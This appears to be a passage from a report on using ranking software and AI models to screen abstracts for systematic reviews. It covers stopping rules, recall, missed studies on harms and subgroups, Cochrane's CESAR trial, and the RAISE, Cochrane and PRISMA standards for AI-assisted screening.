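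Three of the nine quick reviews, all on a drug for Hodgkin's lymphoma, found every study, and the authors would have drawn the same conclusion from them. The other six missed studies, with recall of only 38% to 60%, which makes this a severe test. The authors would have drawn the same conclusion from four of these six, but with less certainty, and could not have drawn any conclusion from the two on cash payments to poor households. However, the authors already knew what their full reviews had found, which may have made them more willing to stand by those findings.

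Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues introduced the method in their 2016 protocol, *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews*. They later tested 14 kinds of shortened search on 60 Cochrane reviews. According to Kusa and colleagues, when a search combined one database with another or with reference lists, review authors would have reached the opposite conclusion in only 2% of cases. Norman and colleagues cite another result from the same group, that searching PubMed alone changed the conclusion in 36% of reviews, usually by lowering confidence, but in only 11% of reviews with at least ten studies.

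Norman's data show the same dependence on size. The last study added changed the estimate by up to 16 percentage points in meta-analyses of five or more studies, by up to 4 points with ten or more, and by up to 2 points with 20 or more. In Marshall's collection, the median meta-analysis had four studies.

All of these experiments treat the finished review as complete, but some reviews miss many eligible studies. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that meta-analyses in that field had missed at least 10% of eligible studies on average, along with 16% of the relevant results in the studies they did find. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that when otto-SR nearly doubled the number of eligible studies in 12 Cochrane reviews, the resulting meta-analyses became significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Some of the added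 studies may be newer than the original searches.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

If some missed studies don't affect a review's conclusions, a team could stop when its estimate stops changing much instead of when it reaches a target recall. Norman and colleagues tried a rule that stops screening when the last two relevant studies have moved the estimate by less than one percentage point on average, when the team has found 15 relevant studies, or when it has read 1,000 candidates without finding another.

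When applied to the largest meta-analysis in each review, the rule required reading about 30% of the candidates and found 70% of the relevant studies. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points. In earlier work, the same group had found discrepancies of about two points just by recalculating published results using the same studies. But even under strict settings, the rule left some estimates off by as much as eight points.

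Fletcher and Stevenson base their two confidence-based rules on deciding whether a diagnostic test detects more than 75% of people with the disease and, separately, whether it gives a false alarm in fewer than 10% of healthy people. They considered both for each of 135 clinical questions. Unlike their decision-theoretic method, these rules don't assign a value to the effort of reading or the harm of mistakes.

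The first rule stops as soon as the 95% interval around the pooled estimate clears the threshold. The second ignores the interval and uses a band around the threshold θ that narrows as studies accumulate. After *i* studies, it stops if every estimate so far is at least

$$\theta + \frac{s(1-\theta)}{i}$$

or if every estimate so far is at most θ − *s*θ/*i*. With *s* = 0.25, as in the main tests, and a threshold of 75%, a first study that puts the test's sensitivity at 82% is enough to stop. If the estimates ever fall on both sides of the threshold, the rule never stops.

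The table compares these rules with two older ones. "Same decision" means the decision that all the available studies would have supported.

| Rule | Same decision, detection | Reading saved, detection | Same decision, false alarms | Reading saved, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval clears the threshold | 93% | 74% | 97% | 85% |
| Narrowing band | 81% | 93% | 89% | 96% |
| Knee method, slope ratio of 2 | 98% | 75% | 99% | 75% |
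| Target method, three studies | 99.6% | 49% | 100% | 49% |

The interval rule left most decisions unchanged with a recall of only 42% for detection and 31% for false alarms, which supports the view that high recall is often unnecessary. For detection, though, the knee method saved slightly more reading and matched the full evidence more often. The interval rule saved more reading only for false alarms, where it saved another tenth but led to a few more wrong decisions.

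The 93% also somewhat overstates how well the rule works. The rule never triggered for 30 of the 135 detection questions, so the team would have read everything and agreement was automatic. All ten disagreements came from the 105 questions where it stopped early, an error rate of nearly 10%. The published figures imply that the complete evidence gave a clear answer for only 78 of those 105. In the other 27, about a quarter of the early stops, the interval had excluded the threshold at some point but would have included it again if the team had read everything, so the rule gave a confident answer that the full evidence didn't support.

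Fletcher and Stevenson caution that their rules may perform poorly when there are few studies, as with rare diseases. They tested the rules only on diagnostic reviews, and each question had at least five usable studies.

### Harms, subgroups and narrative reviews

Missed studies that barely change the average for one outcome can still matter for another. Abstrackr missed three of the 127 studies in the antipsychotics review, a recall of 98%. Gates and colleagues correctly conclude that the missed studies would not have changed the conclusions about the main effectiveness outcomes. One of the three, however, was a large cohort study that linked the newer drugs to type 2 diabetes. Its evidence was of low certainty, but the review had no other data on this serious harm.

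The group's earlier paper, *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening*, argued that missed studies were highly unlikely to change conclusions substantially, because so few were missed when two people took part in screening. The paper did not test this, and its best approach missed exactly the same records, including the diabetes study.

Conclusions about rare harms are especially vulnerable to missed studies because the evidence often comes from one or two large studies. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000. Ten trials that each treat 200 patients would have two cases in total on average, and about 14% of the time they would have none. A cohort of 20,000 patients would have about 20. Missing the cohort would not change the trials' estimate of the drug's benefit, so a stopping rule that monitors that estimate could end screening before the cohort is reached.

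Missed studies can also leave a review with no evidence on a subgroup, even if the overall average hardly changes. Suppose three of a review's 40 studies involve children. If 10% of studies were lost at random, all three would be lost in about one in 1,000 such reviews. The chance would be much higher if the three studies shared a term that the model misreads.

Norman and colleagues advise teams to set a tolerance in the protocol for everything the review needs to establish, including each subgroup, and to stop only when all the criteria are met. This is sound in principle, but a team can't set a tolerance for a harm that nobody has thought of, and few reviews have enough studies to meet all the criteria. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the estimates settled in 91 of the 400 meta-analyses, and only four of the 48 reviews had all their estimates settle. With a tolerance of half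 a point, none did. Most teams would have to read the whole list or stop after a run of irrelevant records, a rule that depends on the ranker.

Narrative reviews, which summarise findings in words, have no pooled estimate to monitor. Gates's team left them out of its analysis of missed studies for lack of time and resources. Norman and colleagues mention a related rule from survey research, where researchers stop when further responses add few new themes. A review team could count themes in the same way, but a study with an unusual theme may also have an unusual abstract, and a ranker might rank it last.

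Any of these errors can pass into clinical guidelines. A panel working from a review's summary cannot tell that a study is missing, or distinguish a harm the review missed from one that nobody has studied. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey in which guideline developers and policy makers would typically accept a wrong answer from one rapid review in ten. They note that courts can examine how some guidelines were made, so leaving out a relevant study can damage trust even when the result is right. They recommend comprehensive methods for national guidelines and drug licensing but are more lenient about urgent questions, partly because many clinical questions have no review at all and the staff who could write one are busy making other reviews exhaustive.

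## Screening with AI in live reviews, and the standards that govern it

Replaying a completed review shows when a team would have reached 95% recall, but a team doing a live review has to choose its prompt, cut-off and stopping rule without that information. Live reviews are therefore the better test of how much time software saves and how people work with it, though they reveal little about which studies it misses.

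### What live use can show

A replay measures the saving as the number of records left unread, but a live team also spends time learning the program, writing prompts and resolving cases where its decisions differ from the model's. In the running example, leaving 8,500 abstracts unread saves one person about 71 hours at 30 seconds per abstract. If preparation takes 40 hours, that offsets more than half of the saving.

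A live team also gets only one attempt, because it lacks the known answers that let benchmark researchers try several prompts and report the best one. The team is just as uncertain about when to stop. EPPI Centre's *Stopping Criteria for Priority Screening*, an undated guide for users of the program EPPI Reviewer, describes how a team can suddenly come across a "new seam" of relevant studies unlike the earlier ones. The software learns from the first of them and moves the others up the list, but a team that stopped just before that point would never know it had missed them.

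People may also screen differently when software is involved. Someone who knows a model will check their exclusions may reject doubtful records more readily, and someone reading a ranked list may pay less attention near the bottom, where almost everything is irrelevant. Callaghan and colleagues say researchers need to better understand how ranking changes people's decisions. A replay can't measure these effects if the recorded decisions were made before the software was introduced.

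The software's misses stay hidden in a live review because nobody reads the excluded records. A missed study may turn up by luck, for example in a reference list, but a report of no known misses is weak evidence of high recall. To measure recall, someone has to screen the excluded records too, so the software saves no work on that review. Virendrakumar, Sharma Waddington and colleagues (2026), in *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes*, plan to do that extra work. They are updating a map of the research on cataracts and will screen the references both by hand and with automation.

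### CESAR: a trial inside Cochrane's own updates

Many reviewers use screening software without good evidence of how well it works. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, but many later stopped. The biggest barrier was not knowing how well a tool performed.

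Cochrane's CESAR study aims to test AI tools in about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) bases the study's design on adaptive platform trials, which test several treatments against one shared control group. Researchers can drop a treatment that performs badly or add a new one without starting again. In CESAR, the tools are the treatments, and the control is the conventional process, in which two trained people complete each step independently.

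The study covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction from the included papers. For each task, the researchers compare people working alone with a semi-automated and a fully automated version. They assign the tools by block randomisation, which keeps random groups similar in size.

Developers submitted 48 tools, and Cochrane chose two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five more in reserve. Cochrane says the choice is not an endorsement. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of the lead investigator's two institutions, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner reports no personal financial interest in either tool.

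The researchers will measure recall and precision, the time from starting a task to having checked results, and how easy the tools are to use. They will also run each fully automated task ten times within one day to see whether recall changes. Same-day runs capture a model's random variation, but would not show the effect of a developer replacing the underlying model months later.

The researchers will also grade each error by its likely consequences. A major error could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected, a moderate one might affect how people interpret the data, and an inconsequential difference probably would not matter. They will then examine how errors affect the meta-analyses and the ratings of the certainty of the evidence. Cochrane calls this the first study that aims to quantify such effects. Gates and colleagues had already recalculated meta-analyses without the studies that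 Abstrackr missed, but they used completed reviews.

For screening, the researchers will drop a tool if its recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. Both figures come from a survey about expectations of AI tools, in which three quarters of users expected more than 80% and a quarter expected more than 95%. The thresholds therefore reflect opinion rather than measured harm from missed studies, and Cochrane acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of "good enough".

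The second threshold is less strict than it looks, because a small sample can't rule out a true recall above 95%. A tool that found 45 of 50 relevant records would stay in the study, while one that found 450 of 500 would be excluded, although both have a recall of 90%. Staying in CESAR therefore doesn't prove that a tool reaches 95%, especially if the updates contain few relevant studies. The 80% threshold makes a difference only when a tool has screened about 15 relevant records or fewer. With more than that, the second threshold would already exclude any tool that falls below 80%.

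CESAR sets no minimum specificity for abstract screening, so a tool could pass on recall by keeping nearly every record. In one test reported on Nested Knowledge's own website, screening against the criteria gave 99% recall and 21% specificity, while screening by the predicted probability of inclusion gave 71% and 46%. Only the first setting would meet CESAR's recall thresholds, but in the running example it would leave people about 7,900 of the 10,000 records to read.

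Searches found no published results from the study as of early December 2026. Cochrane began by training two review teams for a pilot and planned interim analyses for the middle of the year. In September, Cochrane (2026) expected findings later in the year.

### Published reviews that relied on software

In two live projects described earlier, researchers checked a sample of the records the models had excluded. Zabaleta and Lin left 89% of their records unread, with an estimated recall near 93%. The rapid review of software tools left 76% unread, with an estimated recall near 68%.

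Other reviews use software in ways that are harder to evaluate. *Effect of probiotic intake on athletic ability in healthy people*, a 2026 meta-analysis, used both ASReview and Covidence to screen 4,226 records. A team using ASReview can read the whole list or stop early. Covidence also reorders records, but people still judge every abstract, as *Comparing the performance of narrow vs. broad search strategies* explains. So a reader can't tell from the programs' names alone whether anyone left records unread.

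Some teams let software exclude records on narrower grounds than relevance. For *INFOGEST 2.0 Protocol Applied to Animal-Derived Milk and Dairy Products*, a platform called MySLR used each record's publication type to remove reviews, editorials, conference papers and letters. Publication type is easier to judge than relevance, but the result depends on how the database labels each record. If it lists an eligible short research report as a letter, the software will exclude the report before anyone reads its abstract.

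In very broad reviews, a few starting examples can't represent every kind of relevant study. *A hybrid approach to large-scale systematic literature reviews* describes how a team with 90,871 articles used text mining to build a larger and more varied starting set for its ranking software. The evidence that this works comes from simulations, and the researchers note that such software still lacks clear stopping criteria.

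### How each workflow loses relevant records

The table compares workflows on the running example, in which 100 of 10,000 records are relevant and a model's top 1,500 contain 90 of them. It assumes that one person misses 13.4% of relevant records and a pair misses 2.5%, as in the crowd trial, and shows how many relevant records each workflow is expected to miss. A reading means one person reading one abstract.

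| Workflow | Human readings | False exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read everything, in ranked or random order | 20,000 | 2.5 |
| Two people read the top 1,500, one reads the rest | 11,500 | 3.6 |
| One person and the model, keep if either would | 10,000 | 1.3 to 10 |
| One person, who rereads exclusions that the model would keep | about 11,100 | 1.3 to 13.4 |
| One person alone | 10,000 | 13.4 |
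| Model excludes alone, two people read what it keeps, 500 exclusions audited | 3,500 | about 12 |

Using a ranking only to set the reading order saves no reading, but it also adds no false exclusions, provided that people stay as attentive at the bottom of the list as at the top. Callaghan and colleagues mention a variant that saves some reading by having a second person read only the records that are likely to be relevant. This avoids 8,500 readings and is expected to miss about one more relevant record. Relevant abstracts that rank low may be harder to recognise, but even if the single reader missed half of the ten in the lower part of the list, the total loss would be only about seven.

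Suppose the model acts as a second screener, and a record stays in when either the model or the person would keep it. The number of relevant records lost then depends on whether the two miss the same ones. They lose 1.3 on average if their errors are independent, and ten if the person also misses everything the model misses.

A model that only checks a person's exclusions can't remove anything the person kept, so it can only reduce false exclusions, unless the check makes the person less careful. It helps only if the person changes some of those decisions on rereading. They may reject the same abstracts again, and if they always do, the loss stays at 13.4. The estimate of 11,100 readings is probably too high, since people and models tend to keep many of the same doubtful records, which leaves fewer exclusions to reread.

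The model working alone misses about as many relevant records as one person does and requires roughly a third of the reading. But this holds only if the model's recall is 90%, and a team running a live review doesn't know its recall. If recall were 70%, an audit of 500 excluded records would still find no missed records about one time in six. If the unread records included ten relevant ones, the audit would recover only about 0.6 of them on average, and more than half of such audits would recover none.

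### What Cochrane requires, and where 99% comes from

Cochrane's handbook has described active learning since version 6.0, published in 2019. According to Callaghan and colleagues, version 6.3 began to cite research suggesting that early stopping is not an "insurmountable" barrier. Version 6.4, from October 2023, still did not recommend early stopping and did not explain how to tell a well-justified stopping rule from a poor one.

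The handbook is now at version 6.5. In its chapter *Reporting the review*, updated in July 2026, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) tell teams to state how many people took part in each stage of selection, how they resolved disagreements, and which automated processes they used. The instructions on selection don't mention a target recall or a level of confidence. Teams must also explain any departure from their protocol, so a team that planned to read the whole list but stopped early would have to say so.

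Cochrane allows authors to use AI, including for screening, if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. It has also added a subheading to its reviews where authors disclose their use of AI.

*Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (Thomas, McDonald and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that separates randomised trials from other kinds of publication and was calibrated to find 99% of the trials. Some discussions of AI screening attribute a 99% recall standard to Cochrane, but that figure comes from this task, which does not involve judging whether a trial is relevant to a particular review.

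Identifying randomised trials is easier to test than judging relevance, because whether a study is a randomised trial has the same answer in every review, while whether it tested the right drug in the right patients depends on the review. *Data reuse, machine learning and crowdsourcing* describes how Cochrane could draw on hundreds of thousands of records that people had already labelled. An earlier test of the trial classifier, *Automating RCT identification can identify more than 99% of RCTs*, estimated that it could reduce manual screening by 77%. People would still have to find the relevant trials among the remaining records. Cochrane doesn't require 99% recall of every screening tool it tests, as CESAR's thresholds of 80% and 95% show.

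### RAISE, Campbell and PRISMA

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence share an AI methods group. All four have adopted a joint position on AI and direct authors to the RAISE guidance (Responsible use of AI in Evidence SynthEsis). Its fourth version came out in March 2026.

RAISE sorts uses of AI into five grades, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". Under one of the grades in between, "human verification required", a person typically has to read the entire output. If a model excluded abstracts, someone would have to read every abstract it excluded, so the team would save no reading.

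Under "requires validation within the review", a team may use the model's answers once it has shown that they are good enough in that review, for example that they match human performance. This could save work, but validation takes a lot of reading when relevant records are rare. In the running example, a team would have to read about 5,800 randomly chosen records to find the 59 relevant ones needed to support 95% recall. *Rapid Reviews*, a 2026 tutorial, likewise tells teams to validate ranking tools against human judgement, even for reviews where speed matters most.

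Callaghan and colleagues report that Campbell's search guide recommends ranking only as a way to reach relevant papers sooner and does not mention stopping early. PRISMA governs only how reviews are reported. It requires "details of automation tools used in the process" but does not require a team to explain why it stopped screening where it did. A team can therefore comply without estimating how many relevant records it left unread.

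### Five recommendations, and what has changed since

Callaghan and colleagues set out five recommendations in 2024:

1. Researchers who study ranking should agree on minimum criteria for stopping rules.
2. They should test each rule across many datasets, models, recall targets and confidence levels.
3. Guideline bodies should specify which rules are acceptable for which kinds of review, and how teams should report them.
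4. Software developers should build sound rules into their programs, or warn users about the risks of stopping without one.
5. Researchers should claim that a method saves work only if they tested it with a stopping rule.

They propose three minimum criteria for a stopping rule. Users must be able to set a target recall. The rule must give a level of confidence that the team has reached it, and must not depend on a setting that users could choose well only if they already knew the outcome. Stopping after a set number of irrelevant records in a row fails the third criterion. In the worst 5% of the earlier replays that stopped after 50 such records, recall was 53% or less.

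Small reviews have to screen a large share of their records to meet these criteria. Callaghan and colleagues advise teams that can accept more risk to keep using a reliable rule but lower its target or confidence level. Readers would then know how much risk the team had accepted. In the running example, lowering both from 95% to 90% cuts the random draws needed from about 3,830 to about 1,600. With the same change, a team that has found only 18 relevant records would have to draw 54% of the unread pile instead of 95%.

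Only some screening software offers the statistical test for stopping. The browser tool TiAb Review Plugin does, while ASReview counts irrelevant records in a row. The EPPI Centre has no built-in tool to suggest a stopping point, partly because it worries that users would treat the suggestion as guaranteed. Its guide directs them to BUSCAR, a separate web calculator by Callaghan. Users enter how many records they have screened, how many relevant ones they have found, and their target recall, and the calculator assesses the case for stopping.

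The same guide recommends estimating the total number of relevant records from a first random sample, the method that missed its target in about 40% of the earlier replays. In the guide's example, 304 of 1,767 random records are relevant, which gives an estimate of about 3,580 among all 20,799, give or take 370. If the true total were 370 higher, stopping at 3,580 would give a recall of 91%. The guide suggests also waiting until new finds level off, which would reduce the risk of stopping too early.

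Guidelines have developed more slowly on when to stop screening than on disclosure. LSHTM's *Stopping criteria for the responsible use of AI-assisted screening for systematic reviews*, an undated notice for a talk by Callaghan, mentions a possible update to the Cochrane handbook and says that reviewers still lack a common understanding of how to save work while keeping rigorous standards. Callaghan, one of the main advocates of stricter rules, is now Campbell's methods editor for AI and helps to run the joint methods group, and is therefore among the people drafting the next rules.

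Studies have followed the fifth recommendation inconsistently. Fletcher and Stevenson measured the work saved using actual stopping rules, but Sujau and colleagues (2025) reported it at recall levels that a live team could not have known it had reached.

Stricter stopping rules could also cause reviews to miss more studies. Callaghan and colleagues warn that teams without a way to stop early may narrow their database search until they can read every result. Suppose a narrow search retrieves 85 of 100 relevant studies and the team finds them all. Its screening recall is 100%, but it has missed 15 studies, while a team that retrieves all 100 with a broad search and stops at 95% recall misses only 5. No measure of screening would include the first team's 15 missed studies, because they were never in its list.
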